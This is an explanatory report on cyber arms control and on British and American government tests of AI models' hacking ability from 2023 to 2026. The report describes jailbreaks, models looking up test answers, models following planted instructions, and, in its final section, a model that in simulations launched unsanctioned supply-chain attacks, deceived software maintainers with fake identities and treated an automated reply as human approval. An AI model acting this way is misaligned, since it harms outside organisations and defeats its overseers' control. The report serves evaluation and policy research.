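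However, the United States had to invent norms to make satellite reconnaissance acceptable, according to The National Interest's *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (2018). Rivals could in principle develop similar norms for some kinds of network monitoring, or use hotlines to explain an intrusion before it led to a crisis. Borghard and Lonergan argue in *Confidence Building Measures for the Cyber Domain* (2018) that such measures could weaken some of the causes of escalation.

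Such arrangements would make a misunderstanding less likely, but they would not remove the reason for suspicion. A government that promised to tolerate intruders who were only checking compliance would also leave a way in for intruders with other aims. This objection still applies to any agreement that relies on spying inside networks, but it has little bearing on an agreement whose violations are visible from outside.

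### Limiting acts instead of weapons

If states agree not to disable hospitals, the victims can detect most serious violations, such as locked records, without inspectors, and no government has to reveal its exploits. In ESMT Berlin's *Sanction the use of cyberweapons, not the weapons themselves* (2024), Helene Pleil, who co-wrote the interview study, says she prefers such bans because experts see no chance of verifying limits on the tools, as inspections would have to be so intrusive. A ban on certain acts would also stay relevant as the tools changed. One expert in the study thought the states with cyber capabilities could realistically agree on which targets were acceptable.

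Such a ban still depends on attribution, which can be wrong. During the Clinton presidency, American officials suspected Iraq for several days of breaking into government computers, before investigators traced the intrusions to four teenagers. Burgers and Robinson use this case to show how easily governments can misread an attack, and they argue that any country could break an agreement because accurate attribution is impossible. Their claim about attribution was too strong even in 2018, when seven governments attributed the NotPetya attack to Russia. Borghard and Lonergan argue more carefully that attribution has improved, but that some states are better at it than others. A state that identifies the culprit must also convince the other parties to the agreement.

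An innocent state might help with attribution by proving that it was not involved. Reinhold's dissertation, *Towards a Peaceful Development of Cyberspace* (2023), outlines a technical system for giving plausible assurance of this. The design is at an early stage, and a state that preferred ambiguity would have little reason to join. Attribution therefore remains an obstacle, though a smaller one than searching every government computer for hidden code.

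### How much verification is enough

Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that an agreement can be worthwhile without catching every violation, contrary to what some sceptics imply. A state that benefits from an agreement has something to lose by cheating, so a moderate risk of discovery may be enough to deter it. The United States signed the INF Treaty even though American officials understood that the Soviet Union could hide some violations. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because inspections there could have helped the United States choose targets.

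Negotiators can also lower L by proposing a less strict limit. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden bomb matters much less when both sides have a hundred than when both have none. The same reasoning favours a modest limit on cyber operations over total disarmament. It applies less well to exploits, since a single one may give access to thousands of networks.

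The choice of L is partly political. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientific calculation. Each government was deciding how much doubt it would accept. The treaty they signed that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which would have required inspectors. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat, and Daley warns that they may present a political objection as a technical one.

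Several arms agreements began without inspectors because the parties could already observe what they needed to. The naval treaties between the world wars limited the size, total tonnage and guns of large warships, and governments relied on spies and newspapers to check compliance. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and hiding a little extra tonnage brought little advantage. SALT I relied on satellites for verification. When the interwar naval powers discussed limits on aircraft, they reached no agreement. Factories could switch from making civilian aircraft to military ones, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how poorly prepared it was for war.

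This precedent therefore supports an agreement on acts more than one on weapons. An attack that shuts down hospitals is at least as conspicuous as a battleship, even if the attacker is harder to identify than the battleship's owner. A new exploit gives no outward sign. Spying falls between the two, because a careful intruder may copy files for years before anyone notices.

Detection also has to lead to a response. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on an opponent's violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. Borghard and Lonergan argue that a government may discover a cyber operation long after it took place, when punishment has less effect, and may struggle to choose a proportionate penalty for damage that exists only inside computers. China's behaviour after 2015 suggests that the threat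 of sanctions can have some influence, but these difficulties remain.

Technical obstacles explain only part of the reluctance. ESMT Berlin lists a lack of political will among the main challenges, because states are still discovering what cyber tools can do for them and do not want to give up the advantage. Governments' interests can change, though. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible between adversaries.

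Even if governments agreed to limit the use of cyber weapons, a state could comply for twenty years and still hold an exploit that could lock the records of every hospital in a rival country on the first day of a war. The rival would have no way to check whether the state held such an exploit, so it would have good reason to keep exploits of its own.

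## 2023 to 2025: governments begin to test AI models for hacking ability

Anyone who can run an AI model can measure its hacking ability, whereas a state can hide an exploit from every inspector. Until late 2023, most of the people who tested the strongest models for this ability worked for the companies that made them. By the end of 2025, the British and American governments had tested several models before their release, and the American government had begun to publish tests of Chinese models.

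### Bletchley and the new institutes

On 1 and 2 November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said they were "especially concerned" about the risks of frontier AI in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology", and that it could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or not. They included nothing more specific about hacking. They asked developers to test their models and agreed that governments should develop their own expertise, but they set no limits on anyone, including their own intelligence agencies.

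A smaller group, which did not include China, went further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They agreed that models needed testing for dangerous abilities before and after release, and that governments had a growing role in making sure outsiders tested them. Each government was to focus on models developed in its own country and collaborate with others that had "aligned interests". But the participants also recognised that a government must protect its citizens from any model used on its territory, which left room for testing foreign models.

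Britain turned its Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months assembling a team of testers, into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) justifies the institute on the grounds that companies had no common standard for testing their models and outsiders could not verify the results. It also argues that only governments could run national security tests, because the testers would need "access to very sensitive knowledge". Intelligence agencies hold much of the sensitive knowledge about hacking, so the testers overlapped from the start with the people who carry out hacking operations. The institute would not regulate companies, decide on releases or declare any model "safe".

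The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within NIST, the standards body. Both the American and British institutes changed their names in 2025. In February Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the British one would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected its focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to a government statement quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The 2023 list of things to test had included both bias and hacking, so the new name affected the cyber tests less than the rest of the institute's work.

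The American change was larger. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, turned the US institute into CAISI, which NIST (2025) described as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. President Trump's AI Action Plan then directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and to compare the abilities of American and "adversary" systems. The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and NIST now lists "U.S. dominance" of international standards among its aims.

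### Puzzles with a hidden answer

The early tests mostly used "capture the flag" puzzles, which security students solve for practice. The tester hides a string of characters, the flag, where a player can reach it only by solving a security problem. A model passes if it produces the right string, so a computer can mark the test.

A language model only writes text, so the testers connect it to a computer that is sealed off from real systems. They send the model a description of the task and a list of tools. The model writes a command, the testers' software runs it, and the model receives the result along with a record of everything it has done. This repeats until the model submits the flag or runs out of turns. Testers call the surrounding software a scaffold, and a better one can raise the same model's score.

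For its first published results, AISI (2024) tested five unnamed models on 83 puzzles written for high-school students and 12 for university students. Each model had three attempts at each puzzle. The best models solved more than half of the high-school puzzles but made little progress with the university ones. Public puzzles and their solutions might have been in the models' training data, so AISI also wrote ten puzzles of its own. The models did about as well on these, which suggests that they weren't just repeating memorized answers.

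AISI then began to grade tasks by the experience a human would need. Its scale starts with a technical non-expert, followed by an apprentice (one to three years of professional experience), a practitioner (three to ten years) and an expert (more than ten years). The two highest levels are for a moderately resourced and a well-resourced nation state. In late 2024 AISI ran two joint exercises with its American counterpart. AISI used 47 tasks graded on this scale, and its counterpart used Cybench, a set of 40 public challenges.

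The first exercise tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The model solved 32.5% of US AISI's challenges and 36% of UK AISI's apprentice-level tasks, according to the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In the second, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1, which solved 45% of the Cybench challenges in at least one of ten attempts and 35% on an average attempt. The 45% figure better reflects an intruder who can try a hospital's network repeatedly without anyone noticing, while the 35% figure better reflects one who has a single chance.

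Cybench's challenges came from competitions, so the testers knew how long the fastest human team had taken to solve each one. Neither o1 nor the four comparison models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest team more than 75 minutes. AISI's results were less precise. The joint report gives o1's score on apprentice-level tasks as 46% in the summary and 36% in the detailed results. There were only 13 such tasks, so each one accounted for nearly eight percentage points.

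Experts from CISA and the NSA read records of the models' actions and commented on how realistic the challenges were. The NSA was therefore helping to interpret these tests more than a year before the June 2026 executive order gave its director a formal role.

A puzzle can show that a model has a particular skill and can apply it without step-by-step guidance, but not that the model could break into a hospital. A puzzle usually involves one machine, and the player knows that it contains a flaw because someone put it there. AISI's 2024 tasks did not test knowledge of critical infrastructure or the ability to trick staff into giving up a password. Only two of the tasks reached expert level, and none reached the two levels for nation states, whose skill and resources AISI considered inherently difficult to reproduce in an automated test. A government could therefore learn very little from such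 tests about whether a model would help a foreign intelligence service.

Another weakness of public puzzles is that models can look up the answers. CAISI later found models searching online for flags and written solutions to Cybench challenges. In another case, models found a flag accidentally left in a settings file they could access. A high score can therefore reflect skill at finding answers, which would be useful to an intruder but isn't what the testers wanted to measure.

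### Working time and the first ranges

As the models improved, AISI began to measure the length of the tasks they could complete, using a method from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Security experts estimate how long each task would take a skilled human. A model with a one-hour "time horizon" succeeds half the time on tasks that would take an expert an hour.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, this horizon rises from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that it was doubling about every eight months, perhaps faster. If H₀ is the horizon at the start and t is the number of months since then, the horizon at time t is

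H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/8)

On this trend, a horizon of five minutes in early 2023 would grow to about 67 minutes in thirty months.

Measuring tasks by how long a person would need to do them puts easy puzzles and harder jobs on the same scale, but the measure has flaws. AISI relied on estimates of those times, and a task may take long because it is tedious rather than difficult. A 50% chance of success is also poor for an attacker who must get into one particular hospital undetected, but excellent for a criminal who can try a thousand hospitals and exploit any that they breach.

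Scores on tasks grouped by experience level rose over the same period. In late 2023 models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. The figure was just over 10% in early 2024, and by 2025 the best models succeeded about half the time. These are averages over repeated attempts, a stricter measure than the best-of-ten scores in the joint exercises. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level tasks, though it still failed about half the apprentice-level ones.

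Models looked less capable on the first ranges. AISI divided an attack on one range into nine stages, each with its own flag, and published results for the first three. Models completed the easiest of these increasingly often, but rarely completed the other two. AISI scored each stage separately, so the published results do not measure how often a model would have completed several in a row. A hypothetical model with an independent 50% chance at each of nine stages would complete the whole attack about once in 500 attempts. A model can therefore do well on separate tasks but rarely complete an attack, and a modest improvement at every stage can greatly increase its chance of doing so.

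Several features of the tests probably made the models look weaker than they were. AISI staff spent two weeks improving one model's scaffold, and its score on a set of practice tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could also match an earlier score of 25% while processing about 13% as much text. Testers had limited time with each model and spent far less on computing than a human expert would have cost. An attacker with months to work might get more out of the same model. Real operations, however, involve costs, delays and practical difficulties that a controlled test leaves out.

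AISI commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to measure how much a model would help a person, which none of these tests did. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of 157 people, run between September 2025 and January 2026, to see how much access to AI improved the performance of less-skilled attackers. The trial is closer than the other tests to the threat a hospital faces from ordinary criminals, who can correct a model when it goes wrong.

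The testers also tried to bypass models' safeguards, since a dangerous ability matters less if the public can't use it. AISI succeeded with every system it tested. This became harder in some areas. For requests about biological weapons, experts needed ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI often found safeguards much easier to bypass in other areas, where companies had invested less in defences.

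### An American test of a Chinese model

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, the later R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap between the best American and Chinese models was widest in software engineering and hacking.

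When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, it published the scores for most of these models together. The two cyber benchmarks were Cybench and CVE-Bench, which uses publicly catalogued flaws in real software.

| Model | Country | Files anyone can download | CVE-Bench (% solved) | Cybench (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | No | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 | United States | No | 66.7 | 46.9 |
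| gpt-oss | United States | Yes | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Yes | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | Yes | 36.7 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | Yes | 36.0 | 35.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | Yes | 26.7 | 16.7 |

DeepSeek V3.1 trailed the best American model by at least 30 percentage points on both benchmarks. The American lead was much smaller among open-weight models. DeepSeek V3.1 trailed gpt-oss by less than ten points on both benchmarks, and by November Kimi K2 Thinking had overtaken gpt-oss on one of them. The American lead was therefore less reassuring for a hospital worried about criminals using free models than for a trade official.

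CAISI also measured how easily other people could misuse or manipulate the models. With a common method of getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When working as an assistant, it was also 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an outsider. In simulations, assistants that followed these instructions gave away login details and ran harmful software. The finding about planted instructions, which matters to a hospital or other organization that installs the model, was the stronger part of CAISI's case against DeepSeek. An attacker who wants a model that answers malicious requests can remove the refusals from an open-weight American model too.

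CAISI did not need China's cooperation. It ran the downloaded files on local machines rather than through the company's own service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, inspecting an open-weight model does the inspected side almost no harm, because its developer has already given the model to everyone. But the inspection covers only what the developer chose to publish. CAISI could not learn from DeepSeek's files what exploits or unreleased models the Chinese state held, and a company could prevent this kind of inspection by no longer publishing its files.

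Publishing the results changed the purpose of the tests. When the two institutes reported on o1 in December 2024, they warned that their comparisons could not reliably rank the models and did not endorse any of them. Less than ten months later, Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluded that "American AI dominates". CAISI had also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives and compared the models' prices, a comparison more useful for selling models than for defending networks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

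The measurements may well be sound even where the presentation is partisan. CAISI acknowledged that Kimi K2 Thinking had advanced the state of the art among open-weight models, an awkward finding for an agency charged with promoting American leadership. Still, officials in Beijing would have little reason to accept a rival's scores as a basis for agreed limits, particularly when they could not choose the tests. At Bletchley, both governments had promised to help build a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of the risks, and an evaluation that one of them ran alone and announced as a victory did little to build it.

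A public ranking of downloadable models by hacking ability may also help attackers choose one, although they could run the public benchmarks themselves. Defenders probably gain more than attackers do, because they learn what they might face. In 2026, CAISI tested more models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai.

### The British forecast to 2027

In May 2025 Britain's NCSC predicted how AI would change hacking over the next two and a half years. It drew on both classified intelligence and public research, so it could consider what attackers were doing as well as what models could do in tests. British intelligence analysts use set phrases for rough probabilities: "almost certain" means at least 95%, "realistic possibility" 40% to 50%, and "unlikely" 25% to 35%.

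The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* says AI will almost certainly make parts of an intrusion more efficient, and so make attacks more frequent and intense. The NCSC expected AI to improve existing methods more than to create new ones, and thought its help with finding flaws and writing exploits would matter most. The time between a flaw's announcement and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days, and the agency expected AI to shorten it further. It saw a realistic possibility that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences did not improve. It also expected a divide between organisations that kept up and a large number that did not.

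It judged that advanced attacks automated from beginning to end were "unlikely to 2027", and that skilled attackers would automate parts of the work but would have to stay involved.

The NCSC's general forecast has held up well, judging by the warnings its head gave in 2026. Its judgement about automation looks much weaker. In November 2025, six months after the forecast, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that its own model had largely run, though people still directed it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in multi-step attacks, and by December two models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network without human help. Success in a simulation does not show that a model could break into a defended network such as a hospital's, and the forecast period has another year to run. But the NCSC had counted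 on models being unable to carry out a long attack without skilled help, and that obstacle had largely gone.

The growing length of the tasks that models could complete helps to explain the misjudgement. Suppose the best models could complete one-hour tasks in mid-2025. If that length doubled every eight months, it would reach about 13 hours by the end of 2027. AISI later shortened its estimate of the doubling time to about 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, and the newest models of spring 2026 were ahead of even that trend. At 4.7 months, the length would reach about 83 hours, or two working weeks, by the end of 2027. The NCSC's caution was reasonable in May 2025, given the slower trend. The agency had also warned that "technical surprise is likely", and on its own scale an "unlikely" event should happen about three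 times in ten.

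## 2026: what the government tests found

The NCSC had expected models to need skilled help to complete a long attack. AISI tested this on its cyber ranges in 2026. In April, one model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company in three of ten attempts. By November, two newer models were breaking into a much better defended network in every attempt that ran to the end.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

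AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a weakly defended company network of about 20 machines in four sections. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, which serve as checkpoints. TechInformed notes that the later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 16 has done less than half the work. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish the attack.

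"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a factory or power station. It has only seven steps but proved harder than the other range. On both ranges, the model starts with network access, which an intruder at a real hospital would first have to gain.

AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the fragments of words and code that a model reads and writes, so the limit caps how long the model can work. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved models' progress by up to 59% and required no extra skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got further with the same number of tokens. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps of The Last Ones on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8.

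In April AISI published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on the 7th. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, finishing in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. A little over a year earlier, no model could solve any of them. It failed on Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the parts with ordinary computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

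Anthropic then gave AISI a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, the same as Mythos Preview's April result.

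| Reported in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| April | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | None |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
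| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| July | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |

In only ten attempts, two equally capable models could easily score three and six by chance. The first success on Cooling Tower is a clearer sign that the newer version had improved. If so, a government that tests a model once before its release may soon be relying on an outdated result, even if the developer never changes the model's name.

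The July result comes from the joint British and American assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which NIST published after the model's launch but before the release of its files. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models, tested with their safeguards switched off, averaged 28.5. The testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

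Kimi K3 did worse at writing exploits for known flaws. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not get as far as running commands of its own choosing in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 tasks on average. The testers could run only a selection of tests because of how they had to host Kimi K3, and their overall estimate of its cyber ability relied on this one benchmark.

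Results on The Last Ones and the benchmarks do not always match. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on 8 July, GLM-5.2's cyber ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which would put it about four months behind. Yet GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of The Last Ones on average, while Opus 4.6 had reached step 16. If the test conditions were comparable, CAISI's overall estimate did not reflect a difference that would matter in a long attack.

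None of these results shows that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI had built a path through The Last Ones for the models to find. Nobody was monitoring the network, and models weren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access to the network, and that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models.

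### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also estimated how quickly models were improving, using the separate set of shorter tasks from which it calculates time horizons. Its latest estimate requires models to succeed 80% of the time, up from 50% in its earlier trends report. For example, AISI estimated that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

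AISI estimates the doubling time by fitting an exponential curve to the time horizons of the most capable models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated eight months. In February 2026 it repeated the fit for the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared, and got 4.7 months. Time horizons become about 2.8 times as long each year if they double every eight months, and almost six times as long if they double every 4.7 months.

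Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. AISI's set has six tasks that take an expert more than eight hours, the longest taking 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

Going from 16 minutes to 12 hours is a 45-fold increase, or about five and a half doublings, which would take about 26 months at the faster rate. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, so a model on that trend would have reached 12 hours around November 2027. Mythos Preview reached 12 hours in the spring of 2026. Part of the gap may come from the choice of starting point, since Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line.

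The estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's tests of software engineering, a broader but related skill, imply about 4.2 months over the same period. The evidence from long tasks is weaker, because there are only six and AISI has few human timings for them.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of what it allows on its ranges. The limit makes models from different years comparable but understates what the newest ones can do. Without it, they succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI therefore treats the curve as a description of past results. The curve shows that progress took months rather than years, but AISI could not tell whether the two new models had started a faster trend, and the curve can't be used to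 work out when any particular ability arrives.

### Zero Energy

By spring, AISI's tests were becoming too easy, so it built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network whose designers worked out how an intruder might attack it and had other experts review its security. The network follows many of the practices that defenders recommend. AISI had planted a way into The Last Ones for models to find, but it did not do so here, so in principle the network might have been impossible to break into.

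AISI tested three OpenAI models on it. The oldest, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and a twelfth stopped because of an unrelated fault in the testing equipment, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Over four days in mid-November, before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, AISI gave an early version of that model 12 attempts, and all of them succeeded.

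The newest model was also faster and cheaper. Constantin reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest attempt took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median price, a criminal with $10,000 could pay for almost 60 attempts.

AISI says both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) also describes the institute as caught off guard.

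Twelve successes out of twelve are much stronger evidence than three out of ten. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of succeeding in all twelve attempts, so the true rate on this network is probably higher than that. The results show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy reliably, but they are weaker evidence of how many other well-protected networks it could break into, because every attempt was against the same network.

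Three conditions of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack on such a network. One was that AISI had switched off the safeguards against cyber misuse. This doesn't weaken the result as a measure of ability, because safeguards affect who can use an ability without removing it.

The absence of active defenders is more serious. AISI reports that the models compromised a better-secured network, but nobody was trying to detect them and remove them. The median attempt took 15 hours, which would give a hospital with a good security team several chances to notice an intruder. The fastest would fit into a single night shift, when many hospitals have nobody watching the network. The result is more worrying for organisations that rely on well-configured software than for those that also pay people to monitor their networks.

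A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended, which weakens the claim that they broke into the network as its designers had secured it. GPT-5.6 Sol never got through, so the error is unlikely to explain the difference between the models unless it affected only the newer two. It may have saved the Astra models time or turned some failures into successes. Repeating the test with the error corrected would settle this.

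Even with these reservations, the advance since April is large. Mythos Preview had needed a weak network with a planted attack path, and its first version still failed seven times out of ten. AISI plans to test other developers' models on Zero Energy, which would show whether OpenAI's models are exceptional.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating and Irregular's tests

On 7 August, three months before AISI published these results, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". OpenAI confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating on 1 September, its first at that level, and gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating in November.

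A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting zero-days unaided in many well-protected systems, or by carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets. Most of OpenAI's published evidence is about zero-days. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but that benchmark tells the model which flaw to exploit, and a model might have seen public accounts of the flaw in training. OpenAI therefore assembled 20 serious flaws in Chrome's code-running engine that were made public between June and August. Astra wrote working exploits for them far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days during that test. In assessments led by human experts, it also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and turned them into working exploits.

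This is impressive, but it doesn't quite match OpenAI's definition. One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" systems, and it is unclear how much the experts who "led" the assessment helped the models. Zero Energy provides better evidence that the models can carry out new kinds of attack, because in AISI's tests the models worked without human help on a network with no planted route. AISI believes its results support the Critical rating for both Astra models.

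Irregular, a private security company that tested GPT-6 Astra in cooperation with OpenAI, reached a more cautious conclusion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a test called FrontierCyber, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. The challenges use current software and hardware with no planted flaws, and Irregular sorts them by expected difficulty.

| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
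|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are imperfect, but the improvement is still clear. Astra found several zero-days that its predecessor had missed, including one in a widely used database program, and Irregular is reporting them to the software's makers. Astra also succeeded at least once in nine of ten long attack scenarios. Its average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that malicious use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but said it had seen no successful attack on "fully hardened targets".

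OpenAI, AISI and Irregular all report a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, and all found that Astra could discover weaknesses nobody had planted for it. Much of their apparent disagreement about well-protected targets comes from using the word "hardened" (strengthened against attack) differently. AISI's network followed many recommended practices, though not necessarily every available one, and Irregular may reserve "fully hardened" for better-protected targets. Irregular also tested only GPT-6 Astra, so its conclusion does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

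The difference between the browser results is harder to explain. In Irregular's test, the model exploited a browser component with one of the browser's main protections switched off, and Irregular notes that a complete attack would also have to defeat that protection. OpenAI reports that Astra did defeat it. The experts who led OpenAI's assessment may have given the model more help or more time, or the browsers may have differed. Until someone independently repeats the work, OpenAI's claim about unaided attacks on the best-protected software is less well supported than AISI's finding about a company network.

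Irregular's results are also relevant to the lack of active defenders in AISI's tests. In Irregular's tests of evasion, or getting past defences, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, though it had improved sharply in most other areas. If the same is true on a real network, defenders who watch for intruders still have an advantage that Zero Energy did not measure.

### What a model does unasked

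In all these tests, testers told the model to attack. AISI also wanted to know whether a model would attack targets nobody had asked it to attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) recounts that during the summer, AI systems had attacked real targets outside their assigned tests, including in one incident during AISI's own testing.

Some of the systems had attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that the target, and usually many other organisations, will install. Suppose a hospital asks a model to test its records program. If the model finds no flaw, it might try to insert harmful code into a free component of the program, which would also put thousands of other organisations that use the component at risk.

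AISI could not safely let models attempt supply-chain attacks on the real internet. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) therefore used other AI models to simulate the entire outside world, including the people who maintain free software. The researchers ran each of 100 scenarios five times, for up to 200 turns per run. In each scenario, the model had a difficult security task and a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts at the task had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. The researchers also turned off OpenAI's system for blocking misuse, which would probably have stopped much of what followed.

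GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver harmful code to an outside software project in 29% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 6%, and GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios, never tried. Astra sometimes created fake identities to deceive the project's maintainers. Some runs ended while the model was still preparing an attack, so the rates might have been higher with more time.

The researchers looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which Astra had misbehaved most often in early trials. In 82% of these runs, it asked for permission to do something specific. The only reply was an automatic message telling it to continue using its best judgement. Astra treated this as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting in its written reasoning that no human had sent the message. The two older models never asked for permission. Asking would be a useful safeguard if a person were there to answer, but people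 often leave such systems to work alone.

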